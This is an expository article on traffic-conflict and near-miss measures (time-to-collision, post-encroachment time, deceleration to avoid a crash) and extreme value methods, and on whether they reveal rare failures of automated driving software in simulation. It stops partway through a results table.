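# Near-miss measures from road safety as indicators of rare automated-driving failures in simulation

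## Near misses, driving software and simulated tests

A near miss is an encounter in which two road users nearly collide. Traffic engineers study near misses because crashes at any one place are rare. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) points out that a junction where drivers misjudge gaps can stay dangerous for years before its crash record shows it. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) traces the practice to 1968, when General Motors popularised analysing close encounters instead of relying on accidents alone. A surrogate safety measure is a quantity that engineers compute from events without a crash and use in place of crash counts.

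Developers of automated vehicles now compute near-miss measures in simulators, where a good driving system collides too rarely for them to learn much from collision counts. But these measures came from research on human drivers, who make mistakes such as glancing away or misjudging a speed. Software can fail in ways that people rarely do, such as not detecting a parked lorry and driving on without braking. Researchers disagree on whether near misses in simulation reveal rare failures of that sort.

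A traffic conflict occurs when road users approach each other and risk colliding unless one changes speed or direction. A near miss is a conflict that ends without contact but passes a stated threshold of closeness. Studies that record ordinary drivers over long periods call it a near-crash. Analysts choose the threshold, and for time-to-collision, the most common measure, Salah and colleagues give 1.5 seconds as a usual value. An analyst who raises it to 2 seconds will report more near misses from the same driving.

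### Four measures of closeness

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time left before two road users collide if both keep their present speed and direction. For one car following another, let d be the gap between them and v the closing speed, meaning the follower's speed minus the leader's. Then

TTC = d / v, when v is greater than zero.

If the follower is no faster than the leader, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite. For other geometries, Westhofen and colleagues define TTC more generally as the time until the distance between two road users first reaches zero when both are projected forward with a motion model. The choice of model matters a good deal, especially at junctions, where two straight-line projections seldom reach the same point at the same time.

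TTC changes from moment to moment, so an analyst who wants one number for a whole encounter usually takes the lowest:

minimum TTC = the smallest value of TTC(t) over all times t in the encounter.

Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022), in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts*, credit both time-to-collision (TTC) and the use of its minimum to Hayward in 1971. Researchers in the Swedish tradition prefer time-to-accident, which is the TTC when the first road user begins evasive action. Minimum TTC has nearly replaced it in studies that use recorded or simulated trajectories. Johnsson and Laureshyn call the reasons purely pragmatic, because a computer can easily find the lowest number in a sequence but has difficulty detecting the start of an evasive action. For *AgentDrive*, Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026) had a language model write 300,000 driving scenarios, ran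 them in a simulator, computed measures such as minimum TTC, and then used a set of rules to label each outcome as safe, inefficient or unsafe.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits crossing paths. It is the time between one road user leaving the crossing point and the other reaching it:

PET = (time the second road user enters) − (time the first road user leaves).

If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 12.0 seconds and a turning car reaches it at 13.1 seconds, PET is 1.1 seconds. Calculating it doesn't require predicting anyone's motion, and it applies even if the two were never on a collision course. Unlike a falling TTC, however, PET cannot prompt an automated vehicle to brake during the encounter, because it can be calculated only once the encounter is over.

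The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would just prevent the collision. A follower that brakes at rate b behind a leader at steady speed closes a further v²/(2b) before the two speeds match. Setting that distance equal to the gap d gives

DRAC = v² / (2d).

If the leader is also braking, the follower must brake at this rate plus the leader's braking rate, as long as both cars are still moving when their speeds match.

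Two encounters can have the same TTC but different DRACs. A car 20 m behind another, closing at 10 m/s, has a TTC of 2 seconds and needs to brake at 100/40 = 2.5 m/s². A car 40 m behind, closing at 20 m/s, also has a TTC of 2 seconds, but it needs to brake at 400/80 = 5 m/s². In general, DRAC = v / (2 × TTC), where v is the closing speed, so at a fixed TTC the braking required is proportional to closing speed. *Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), which presents a simulator from Waymo and Google DeepMind, treats any acceleration or braking beyond 6 m/s² as infeasible, roughly the largest value in its recordings of real driving. By that limit, the first car has plenty of braking in reserve and the second has very little, but a count of encounters below some TTC threshold would treat them the same.

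### From sensors to steering

A driving stack is the software that perceives, predicts and plans for an automated vehicle. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical stack as a sequence of steps. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect and classify the objects around the car and estimate their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning chooses the car's path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

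Each stage of the software passes the next an output that an engineer can read, such as a list of boxes with speeds attached, which helps in tracing faults. A car might pass a cyclist with far too little room because perception placed her half a metre from her true position, because prediction wrongly showed her stopping at the kerb, or because the planner received correct information and still chose a path with a thin margin. A roadside observer would record the same near miss in all three cases.

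In an end-to-end learned stack, developers train the whole path from sensor data to driving output as a single system, using driving errors to adjust even the layers that first process the images. Nebot and Berrio Perez's main example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, in which one neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The term has since broadened, and in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that many systems called end-to-end still produce object lists, maps or forecasts inside the network. They apply the term wherever the parts are trained together towards the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed system whose components exchange learned numerical codes and are trained end to end, but also output explicit objects and road features.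 A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

Testers can bypass perception in a modular stack and feed object positions directly to the planner, but a network that goes straight from pixels to a path has no interface for such input.

### What the simulator feeds the software

An open-loop test involves no simulated driving. The software proposes a path from recorded sensor data, and the tester compares it with the path the recorded driver took. Because the car never follows the software's plan, mistakes cannot build on one another. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the plan, the scene changes accordingly, and the software must respond to the result. The software can therefore drive the car into a near miss only in a closed-loop test.

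*Choose Your Simulator Wisely* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) sorts simulators into five classes by the research task each suits. For near misses, three classes, based on the input the driving software receives, are enough.

Traffic microsimulation is the oldest kind. The US Federal Highway Administration's guidance, *Traffic Analysis Toolbox Volume III* (2019), defines it as modelling individual vehicle movements, second by second or finer, to assess how highways and streets perform. The vehicles follow one another and change lanes by simple rules, so one computer can simulate a whole city. The models usually contain no driving stack. An "automated vehicle" is typically another rule with shorter reaction times, and its near misses result from that rule.

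Object-level simulation runs real planning software but gives it a ready-made description of the scene. In Waymax, the planner receives the position, heading, speed and dimensions of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, along with traffic lights and road edges. Each scenario starts from the first second of a nine-second recording of real traffic, after which software agents can control the other road users. Fu and colleagues left sensors out deliberately because they see learning to drive as mainly a problem of behaviour. *V-Max* (2025), which presents a training framework built on Waymax, describes the result as "perfect perception of the scene", although the framework can also hide objects behind one another or add noise. With perfect perception, the test cannot reveal that a driving stack would miss a cyclist on a real street. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating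 Perception and Prediction* (2020) proposes training a neural network to imitate the output of the stack's own perception and prediction, then giving the planner that imitation instead of the exact scene.

Sensor-level simulation supplies synthetic camera images or lidar returns, so the whole stack has to work. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to make them. Game engines give full control, but their images differ visibly from real sensor data. Generative models make photorealistic scenes that may be inconsistent from one moment to the next. Reconstruction rebuilds a recorded drive in three dimensions and looks convincing near the original route, but gets worse as the simulated car moves away from it. In industry, Waymo (2026) generates matching camera and lidar data with a model built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, including data for scenes its cars have never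 encountered, such as a tornado.

One recent method, *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026), does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It skips the images and predicts the internal numerical representation that the stack's perception would have computed from them, and the rest of the stack then runs on that prediction. Each step takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds. The method saves time by bypassing the perception network, so, like object-level simulation, it does not test that network.

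Every simulator holds the actual position and speed of everything in its scene (the ground truth), so a tester can compute time to collision (TTC) from that rather than from what the driving software perceived. If the software misses a pedestrian, the TTC to that pedestrian still falls as the car approaches.

### Why collisions are hard to count

Suppose a driving system completes n independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate per run were p, the chance of so clean a record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives np ≈ 3, and so

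upper bound ≈ 3 / n.

Ten thousand runs without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. A developer needs three million runs without a failure to support a claim of at most one failure per million runs.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that demonstrating reliability for injuries and deaths on real roads would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a news article on that study, gives the best-known figure, which is 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate no worse than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This figure follows from the 3/n rule, with miles in place of runs. In February 2026 Waymo reported nearly 200 million driverless miles, which would be too few even with no deaths.

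Simulated miles cost far less than road miles, and Waymo has driven billions of them, but comparing versions of the software still takes a lot of computing time. If one version fails once in 100,000 runs and another fails twice, telling them apart at the usual standards (5% significance, 80% power) takes about 2.4 million runs of each. At 0.05 seconds per step, a 200-step run takes 10 seconds, so testing each version would keep a single machine busy for nine months. Developers can divide the runs among many machines, but they have many versions to test, and a strict count starts again whenever the software changes.

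*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that failure-rate estimates rest on modelling assumptions that need justifying, for instance that trips are independent and drawn from one unchanging distribution. Simulated test sets can easily violate the independence assumption. A thousand variants of one left turn, each with the oncoming car a metre further back, hold much less information than a thousand unrelated trips, so a bound of 3/1,000 would be too optimistic.

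Near misses could make up for a shortage of collisions because they are more frequent. If a system has 500 near misses for every collision, the same runs yield 500 times as many events to analyse, though those events may not provide the information that collisions would have.

### What it means to flag a rare failure

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "flag", which covers three different jobs.

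One use is to pick out individual faulty runs. Suppose ten of a million simulated runs contain a dangerous fault, and a TTC threshold marks 5,000 runs, including eight of the faulty ones. An engineer who reviews the marked runs will find a fault in one of every 625. The mark is therefore nearly worthless for judging a single run, but it is excellent for choosing which runs to review, since only one in 100,000 runs drawn at random would contain a fault. The threshold still misses two faulty runs, and if their faults are of a kind that never produces a low TTC, reviewing marked runs will never find them.

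A failure rate can be estimated from near misses without identifying the faulty runs, but only if the ratio of near misses to failures is dependable. At 500 near misses per failure, for example, 2,500 near misses imply about five failures. A ratio learned from human drivers, or from an earlier version of the software, may not hold for the system under test.

A developer deciding whether to release an update often wants only to rank the new version against the old. An error in the ratio between near misses and collisions doesn't affect that ranking if it is the same factor for both versions, but it can if the update changes the ratio. For example, a new version that follows other cars more closely but detects pedestrians more reliably could produce more near misses and fewer collisions, and a ranking by near misses would then put the worse version first. Thresholds are a smaller problem. *Which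 Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) shifted a car's path sideways in one collision scenario and recomputed the scores at each position. The TTC and PET scores changed abruptly near their thresholds, so two versions that drive almost identically may still get very different scores.

A measure may therefore serve one of these purposes and fail at another. Largely for this reason, Westhofen and colleagues argue for choosing measures to suit the application. They cite earlier work by Junietz that distinguished extrapolating an overall risk from finding critical scenarios in data.

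### Four positions

Researchers hold four main views of what near misses can do for the testing of automated vehicles.

- Near misses and crashes form one continuum, often drawn as a pyramid with ordinary encounters at the base and fatal crashes at the tip, so that fewer near misses should mean fewer crashes.
- Crash rates can be extrapolated from near misses with extreme value theory, which, as Salah and colleagues explain, fits the tail of a measure's distribution and extends it to the point of collision.
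- Near misses should guide the search for failures, which *Scenario Generation in Roundabouts with Adjustable Interaction Intensity* (2026) describes as finding dangerous cases efficiently on a limited simulation budget.
- Warning signs must be sought inside the driving system, for example in its uncertainty about what it has detected, because TTC and its relatives treat the vehicle as a black box.

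## The view that near misses and crashes form one continuum

Christer Hydén, a traffic engineer at Lund University in Sweden, did the most to develop the continuum view. In 1973 his department began work on a method for counting near misses. Hydén observed that dangerous junctions tend to have many near misses, and he also argued that a near miss and an accident (the Lund researchers' word for a crash) start with the same kind of breakdown between two road users. In his view, the outcome depends largely on how late someone reacts and how fast they are going at the time. If he was right, an engineer who watches a junction for a week can learn roughly how many accidents to expect there and what is likely to cause them.

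### From brake lights to serious conflicts

Hydén's method grew out of an American one. According to Svensson's *A method for analysing the traffic process in a safety perspective* (1998), Perkins and Harris, two researchers at General Motors, wanted to know in the late 1960s whether the company's cars differed from other makes in safety. Their observers stood at junctions and counted evasive actions, which they recognised mainly from brake lights and lane changes. The Dutch researcher Van der Horst notes in Kraay's *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Traffic Conflicts Techniques* (1982) that two people could assess a whole junction in three 12-hour sessions, with one counting conflicts and the other traffic.

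In 1970, Campbell and King identified conflicts at two rural junctions by counting brake lights, which are easy to observe. They found no significant association between conflicts and reported accidents. Many drivers seemed to have braked only for comfort or as a precaution. The association became much stronger when Campbell and King left out rear-end conflicts and rear-end accidents. *Review of Traffic Conflicts Technique Studies* (Kraay, 1983) summarises a larger US federal test, covering 392 junctions, which found that conflicts and accidents were associated. But *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique* (Oppe, 1977) reviewed the literature and found no substantial relation between the two, although results were better in the few studies that counted only serious conflicts.

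In the same year, researchers from several countries met in Oslo and agreed on a definition of a conflict. Laureshyn and Várhelyi's observer's manual, *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), gives it as a situation in which there is "a risk of collision if their movements remain unchanged", where "their" refers to the road users. Svensson gives a stricter version, in which a collision must be "imminent". Under either definition, a brake light alone no longer counts as a conflict. The British researchers stopped recording their mildest grade of conflict after 1979, because such events did not fit the Oslo definition and correlated only weakly with accidents.

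### Hydén's pyramid

Hydén pictured traffic as a pyramid. Undisturbed passages, in which road users pass independently of each other, form the base. Potential conflicts come next, where two road users have to cross each other's routes and adjust early and smoothly. In a slight conflict, they are on a collision course, but whoever takes evasive action does so under control. In a serious conflict, the evasive action starts so late that the encounter could easily have ended in an accident. Accidents form the tip, where the evasive action came too late or there was no time for any.

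Svensson reproduces estimates from American and Finnish data that an average driver has a near-accident about every 2,000 km, an accident every 150,000 km, an injury accident every 2 million km and a fatal accident every 40 million km. That is 75 near-accidents for each accident and 1,000 for each injury accident. If these ratios are stable, an engineer can count events in the middle of the pyramid and calculate the number at the tip. Hydén did this with fixed conversion factors rather than extreme value theory, which the next section covers.

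Svensson graded the severity of encounters between drivers and pedestrians at three junctions, two with traffic signals and one without. She found few events at either end of the scale, so the distribution looked more like a diamond than a pyramid. Where cars drove straight ahead, encounters at the junction without signals clustered at fairly high severities, though not the highest, while those at the signalised junction were spread across many levels. Svensson thought the clustered pattern might be safer, because regular experience of moderately severe encounters keeps people alert and prevents the most severe ones. If so, a junction that looks calmer could occasionally produce a very dangerous event.

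This is an interpretation of three sites, but if it is right, fewer near misses do not always mean fewer accidents, even among human road users. The mechanism she proposes also depends on road users learning from close encounters, which a driving stack does not do unless its developers update it.

### Grading a conflict

Hydén and his colleagues based the Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique on the pyramid, and Laureshyn and Várhelyi describe its steps. Observers train for a week and then work at the roadside with a pencil and a recording form, often with a video camera as a backup.

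1. The observer checks that two road users are on a collision course, meaning that they will collide unless one of them acts.
2. The observer notes who takes evasive action first. The manual calls this person the relevant road user.
3. The observer estimates the relevant road user's speed just before the action (the conflicting speed) and distance from the point of collision. Dividing distance by speed gives the time-to-accident (TA).
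4. The observer plots TA and conflicting speed on a diagram whose curved lines mark off numbered severity levels. A shorter TA or a higher speed gives a higher level, and conflicts above level 26 count as serious.

If both road users react at once, the observer grades each of them and keeps the lower severity.

One conflict in the manual's example table involves a car and a cyclist who went through a red light. The conflicting speed was 32 km/h (8.9 m/s) and TA was 1.1 seconds, so the collision point was about 10 m away. The table puts this conflict at level 26, right at the line. Another conflict with the same TA but a conflicting speed of only 10 km/h gets level 25. The DRAC formula again gives the minimum braking needed to stop short of the collision point, v / (2 × TA), where v is the conflicting speed. This is 4.0 m/s² at 32 km/h and 1.3 m/s² at 10 km/h.

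Hydén, Gårder and Linderholm, also writing in Kraay's 1982 proceedings, explain that the original technique of 1974 treated any conflict with a TA of up to 1.5 seconds as serious, regardless of speed. They concluded that the threshold should rise with speed. The lines on the present diagram are based on how well a motor vehicle can stop on dry asphalt. Speed is also a rough proxy for how badly a collision would injure someone.

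A scale based on braking suits drivers, who brake in more than 90% of their evasive actions. Cyclists more often swerve, and a pedestrian can stop almost instantly. Cyclists and pedestrians are also often the first to react, and their low speed then lowers the severity grade, however fast the car is going. To compensate, Svensson suggested lowering the threshold for serious conflicts to level 25 or 24. Another Lund researcher, Shbeeb, proposed always using the motor vehicle's speed in conflicts with pedestrians.

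### How well observers measure

Observers using the technique have to judge fractions of a second by eye. Researchers tested how well they do this in Malmö, Sweden, in 1983. Eight national teams watched the same three junctions for 47 hours over nine days, each using its own method, while a Dutch group filmed the traffic (Kraay, 1985, *An International Study on the Calibration of Traffic Conflict Techniques*). The teams recorded 974 conflicts in total. The highest count was more than four times the lowest, partly because some teams included minor events. The teams disagreed mostly about which encounters to count. When several teams scored the same conflict, they largely agreed on its severity, and minimum TTC, measured from the film, explained their ratings better than any other measure.

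Hydén later compared the Swedish observers' estimates with the film. According to Svensson, their time-to-accident (TA) values were off by 0.05 seconds on average and their speeds were 3 km/h too low, but they missed about 26% of the conflicts they should have scored. She calls these results very encouraging, which seems fair for the average error. However, the observers also tended to overestimate short TAs and underestimate long ones, which would make some of the most dangerous conflicts look milder than they were.

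In Malmö, the Swedish team did not record about half of the filmed conflicts with a minimum time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds. This is partly because the definitions differ. A driver might start braking at a time to accident (TA) of 2 seconds and still reach a minimum TTC of 1.2 seconds, so the two measures can fall on opposite sides of the same threshold. Kraay suggests that observers also considered which road user was going first, for example whether the front of a car was approaching a cyclist or a cyclist was approaching the side of a car.

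The observers also seem to have applied their own rules loosely. Laureshyn and Várhelyi report that when researchers re-examined serious conflicts with accurate video tools, they often found that the road users were not strictly on a collision course and would have missed each other by a very short time. They conclude that an automated version of the technique may need different definitions and would then need new validation. Johnsson and Laureshyn add that studies in which human judgement shaped the choice of conflicts found much better correlations with crash counts than recent automated studies have. The Swedish evidence therefore supports counts made by trained people applying a somewhat flexible rule, which is a different measure from a developer's count of simulated encounters with a minimum TTC below 1.5 seconds.

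### Whether conflicts predict accidents

Researchers have asked how well engineers can estimate the number of accidents from conflicts (product validity) and whether conflicts come about in the same way as accidents (process validity).

Hauer and Gårder (1986) gave the standard definition of product validity in *Research into the Validity of the Traffic Conflicts Technique*. They defined the safety of a place as the number of accidents to expect there per unit of time. The count in any one year is only a rough guide to that number, because accidents are partly a matter of chance. A technique is valid if its estimates of the expected number are unbiased, or right on average, and their variance is satisfactorily small. This makes validity a matter of degree and lets an engineer compare conflicts with the obvious alternative, the accident record.

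Hydén's group estimated conversion factors between conflicts and accidents. They observed 115 junctions in Malmö and Stockholm for about seven hours each and compared the conflicts with seven to eight years of police-reported injury accidents. They estimated about 3 injury accidents per 100,000 serious conflicts between cars at low speed, and about 77 per 100,000 serious conflicts at higher speed between a car and a pedestrian or cyclist. This is equivalent to between 1,300 and 32,000 serious conflicts for each injury accident, close to Svensson's range of 1,000 to 30,000.

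A later table, in Almqvist and Hydén's *Methods for Assessing Traffic Safety in Developing Countries* (1994), gives the number of injury accidents per 100,000 conflicts. The rate ranges from 1 for the milder conflicts between cars meeting at a narrow angle to 70 for the more severe conflicts between a car and an unprotected road user. If an observer recorded three of these more severe conflicts in 30 hours, the same frequency over 4,000 daytime hours a year would give 400 conflicts. The estimate would then be 400 × 70 / 100,000 = 0.28 injury accidents a year, or about one every three and a half years. If all 400 were of the mildest kind, the estimate would be one accident in 250 years. A total count of near misses is therefore of little use unless the engineer also knows what kinds of encounter it includes.

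Hauer and Gårder's definition also shows when conflicts are worth using. Suppose an engineer expects m accidents at a junction over the years for which there are records. If accidents occur independently and at random, the relative standard error of an estimate based on the accident count is

1 / √m.

An estimate based on conflicts has two sources of error, the limited number of conflicts observed (c) and the relative uncertainty of the conversion factor (r). Together they give a relative error of roughly

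√(1/c + r²).

With 30 conflicts and a factor uncertain by 50%, the estimate from conflicts has an error of 53%. At a quiet junction where m is 1.5, the accident record has an error of 82%, so conflicts give the better estimate. At a busy junction where m is 20, the record's error is only 22%, so the engineer should use the accidents.

Svensson's 1992 validation study of the Swedish traffic conflict technique found that conflicts were better than accident records for estimating the expected number of accidents where accidents were infrequent. In the United States, Migletz and colleagues reported in 1985 that some types of conflict gave estimates nearly as accurate as those from past accidents, and just as precise.

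A simulator can generate millions of conflicts, which reduces 1/c almost to zero but does not reduce r. For a new driving stack, r may be large because the developer has few real crashes to calibrate the factor with.

Even for human traffic, the Lund researchers are cautious about predicting absolute numbers of accidents. Laureshyn and Várhelyi write that engineers can convert serious conflicts into expected accidents "with a reasonable accuracy", but on the next page they list among the technique's disadvantages that the conversion "is not very accurate". The weaker claim that junctions with more serious conflicts tend to have more accidents is easier to defend.

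Traffic volume could explain part of the relation between near misses and crashes, since a busy junction will have more of both. Güttinger, a Dutch researcher who studied child pedestrians, tested for this by observing 25 stretches of road for 34 hours each. His results, in Kraay's proceedings, show a correlation of 0.82 between serious conflicts and recorded accidents once he left out encounters with cyclists, whose collisions with pedestrians were seldom recorded. When he held various measures of traffic constant, the correlation was still between 0.77 and 0.79. These figures may not apply to roads in general, because he chose the sites to include a range of accident counts. He thought his method was suitable for comparing places but not yet for predicting accident rates.

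A more recent attempt, Johnsson's *Surrogate Measures of Safety with a Focus on Vulnerable Road Users* (2020), was less successful. Johnsson tried to validate several measures with three weeks of video from 26 signalised junctions in seven European countries. The countries' crash records were not comparable, and the events that human observers picked out did not match those that a computer found. The number of critical events identified by minimum TTC and PET also rose with the number of times road users simply met. In a smaller study limited to Scandinavia, minimum TTC did measure safety to some extent, and PET less so. These results are a reason for caution about relying on minimum TTC and PET, but they do not contradict the older studies, since the Swedish technique uses neither measure.

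### Whether a conflict can lead to a collision

Hydén's main evidence on process validity came from comparing the moments before injury accidents with those before conflicts. Information about the moments before an accident was hard to get, so he compared events only from the start of evasive action. As Svensson describes the results, accidents tended towards shorter TAs and higher speeds, as the pyramid implies, but the two groups overlapped a good deal. Encounters with the same TA and speed sometimes ended in injury and sometimes in a near miss. Road users also braked, swerved or accelerated in much the same proportions in both groups. Hydén took this as support for a single continuum.

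The comparison shows that accidents and conflicts look alike after someone has reacted, but it cannot establish that they had the same causes. Researchers have since studied those causes with cameras inside ordinary people's cars.

Some researchers reject the continuum on logical grounds. Güttinger described the disagreement in 1982. One side defines a conflict as the dangerous situation before the evasive action, which may or may not end in a collision. The other defines it as the result of a successful evasive action. A conflict in this second sense cannot lead to a collision, because the collision has already been avoided. Conflicts and collisions are then alternative outcomes, and one does not necessarily predict the other. Johnsson raises the concern that the outcome might depend on a factor that is always present in collisions and always absent from near misses.

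Svensson concedes that a particular conflict, repeated exactly, would never become a collision. But she argues that engineers reason from many similar conflicts at the same place, each under slightly different conditions, rather than from a single one. In her view, an accident happens when several possible failures occur together, and a conflict related to that accident is an event in which at least one of those failures did not occur.

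Her argument is easier to assess in symbols. Suppose a driver glances away just as a pedestrian steps out without looking, and the probability of this combination is q. Let f be the probability that neither of them then recovers in time. Accidents occur with probability q × f and conflicts with probability q × (1 − f), so the number of accidents per conflict is

f / (1 − f),

which is close to f when f is small. On this reading, Hydén's conversion factor is the chance that recovery fails, multiplied by the chance that the resulting accident injures someone and reaches the police records. It can carry over from one junction to another as long as people recover about equally well at both.

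This seems a good answer for conflicts graded by TA, because TA describes the situation before anyone knows how it will end. It is a weaker defence of minimum TTC and PET. If the lowest TTC of an encounter is above zero, for example, we already know that no collision took place. For this reason, Johnsson and Laureshyn call the theoretical case for predicting crashes from such measures "quite shaky". The predictions may still be useful, however. Güttinger defined a serious conflict by its outcome, as a sudden reaction with about a metre or less between the two road users, and still found a correlation of 0.82.

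For an automated vehicle, the weak point in Svensson's reply is f. A driving stack that detects a pedestrian and brakes sooner than a person would has a lower f than a human driver. If the stack has not detected her, it does not brake or steer to avoid her, and f depends entirely on what she does. The ratio of accidents to conflicts could therefore differ greatly between two faults in the same software.

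### When nobody reacts

The Swedish technique measures severity at the moment someone reacts, so a road user who never reacts has no TA. Road users on a collision course avoid contact only if at least one of them notices in time, but an accident can happen without anyone noticing. The cameras in Malmö recorded three slight collisions, one of them caused by a waiting car that accelerated, and Kraay reports that nobody took evasive action in any of them. Van der Horst had already relayed this criticism in 1982, noting that a definition of conflicts should allow for collisions without evasive action.

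Hydén's comparison concerned road users who reacted, even if too late. When software fails to detect a parked lorry, neither vehicle reacts, so the encounter can go from ordinary driving to impact without becoming a conflict that an observer could grade.

If the software instead fails to detect a cyclist, she may swerve, and that makes her the relevant road user. Suppose she is riding at 15 km/h with 1.7 seconds left before a collision. The manual's example table grades this conflict at level 24, two levels below the threshold for a serious conflict. The car's speed is not used in the grading.

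## The view that crash rates can be extrapolated from near misses

Hydén's conversion factors depended on crash records, and the developer of a new driving stack has almost none. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the rarest values in a set of measurements, does not require them. Engineers first used it to work out what forces a structure must withstand. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, gives the example of a sea wall. An engineer with ten years of sea levels can fit a curve to the highest of them and extend it to estimate the highest level to expect over the next hundred years, even if the sea has never come that high. In traffic, the engineer fits the curve to the closest encounters and extends it to the point of contact to estimate how often crashes will happen.

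*Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) credits Campbell and colleagues with bringing the theory into road safety in 1996, and Songchitruksa and Tarko with developing it in detail in 2006. Researchers who use the theory accept Hydén's continuum and further claim that near misses become rarer the closer they come to contact, in a pattern regular enough to estimate how often contact will occur.

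### Fitting a curve to the closest encounters

Analysts usually reverse the sign of time to collision (TTC), so that a larger number means more danger. An encounter with a minimum TTC of 1.5 seconds becomes −1.5, and a collision has a value of zero. They then choose the extreme values in one of two ways.

In the block maxima method, the analyst divides the observation time into equal blocks and keeps only the most dangerous value, M, from each. If the blocks are long and the values independent, the maxima approach a generalised extreme value distribution, much as averages approach the normal curve:

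Pr(M ≤ x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Here μ is the curve's location, σ is its spread, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly its tail thins out. The chance of a crash in one block is 1 minus the function's value at x = 0. The approximation is poor when blocks are short, but long blocks leave few maxima to fit. The method also wastes data because it keeps only the worst near miss in each block, even when the two worst of the week fall in the same one.

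The peaks-over-threshold method keeps every event beyond a chosen threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the part beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold is close to a generalised Pareto distribution. Let u be the threshold as a TTC, say 1.5 seconds. The chance that a near miss goes more than y seconds below it is then

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

A crash is a near miss that goes the whole way down to zero, so y = u, and the chance that an event beyond the threshold is a crash is

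R = (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is zero, this becomes exp(−u/σ). If ξ is negative, the curve ends σ/|ξ| seconds below the threshold, and R is zero when that point comes before contact. The method counts any part of the curve beyond contact as crashes, although it would correspond to a negative TTC, which has no physical meaning.

R applies to a single near miss, so the analyst still has to multiply by how often near misses occur. With m of them in t hours of observation, and T hours in a year,

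crashes per year = m × (T/t) × R.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 seconds, σ is 0.3 and ξ is −0.1. Then R = 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If a near miss of this kind happens once every ten hours, there are 876 a year, and the estimate is 0.86 crashes a year. The result depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. With ξ at 0, R rises to about 1 in 150. With ξ at −0.2, the curve ends exactly at contact and R is zero.

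### Where the tail begins

If the threshold is too lenient, ordinary encounters enter the sample and the Pareto curve no longer describes it, which biases the estimate, while too strict a threshold leaves so few events that the estimate becomes erratic. Analysts usually plot the fitted parameters against a range of thresholds and look for a range where they are stable. As Yue and colleagues say, it is hard to judge by eye where a line is straight or flat, and several thresholds may look acceptable. Some researchers use a fixed share of the data instead, but they have chosen different shares (5%, 10% and 12%).

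Yue and colleagues had the model estimate the threshold from the data. They fitted one curve to ordinary conflicts and a Pareto curve to extreme ones, with the threshold as the point where the model switches from the first to the second. They also let the threshold shift between signal cycles as traffic changed, and combined data from several sites so that each fit could draw on the others. Lai Zheng and Tarek Sayed, two of Yue's co-authors, had developed much of this approach in earlier work. The team measured PET in 11 hours of video from three signalised junctions in Surrey, British Columbia. Their crash estimates were closer to the insurer's records than estimates based on thresholds chosen in the usual ways.

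This removes the judgement by eye, but the analyst must still choose a curve for the ordinary conflicts. When Yue and colleagues replaced a normal curve with a Cauchy curve, which has heavier tails, the base threshold at the third junction fell from 1.47 to 1.09 seconds. They preferred a lognormal curve, which fitted the data best.

### Five junctions in Leeds

Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, tested the whole procedure in simulation. They modelled five four-arm junctions with traffic signals in Leeds, England, and compared their predictions with police records of crashes between vehicles from 2021 to 2023.

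Liu and colleagues simulated each junction with two kinds of traffic. In the first, vehicles followed the Wiedemann model, a standard set of driving rules, in the open-source simulator SUMO. In the second, a neural network controlled the vehicles. The company Inverted AI had trained it on more than 1,000 hours of recorded traffic from 19 countries. For each junction and kind of traffic, Liu and colleagues ran five one-hour simulations with traffic volumes that matched the weekday morning peak. The neural network took about ten hours of computing per simulated hour. It works best over short periods, so they ran it in ten-second segments.

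For every pair of vehicles, they computed a two-dimensional TTC, which projects the vehicles' rectangular outlines forward along their relative motion and so works for turning traffic. They took the minimum TTC for each encounter and fitted Pareto curves in two ways. For the separate fits, they fitted one curve to each of the five repeats and averaged the predictions. For the pooled fit, they fitted a single curve to the conflicts from all five repeats.

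The rule-based traffic gave no usable predictions. Its vehicles followed nearly identical paths, so their minimum TTCs clustered in separate peaks that a single smooth tail could not fit. At four junctions the fitted shape parameter was below −1, where the estimates are invalid, and at the fifth the prediction was zero. A second rule-based model did no better. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers got good predictions from the Wiedemann model, but only after calibrating it to recordings from the junctions they studied. Liu and colleagues used the default settings because planners cannot record traffic at a junction that has not been built.

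The table gives the results for the learned traffic, in crashes per year.

| Junction | Police records | 95% interval | Separate fits | Pooled fit | Crashes counted in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.00 | 0.21–2.92 | within interval | within interval | 0 |
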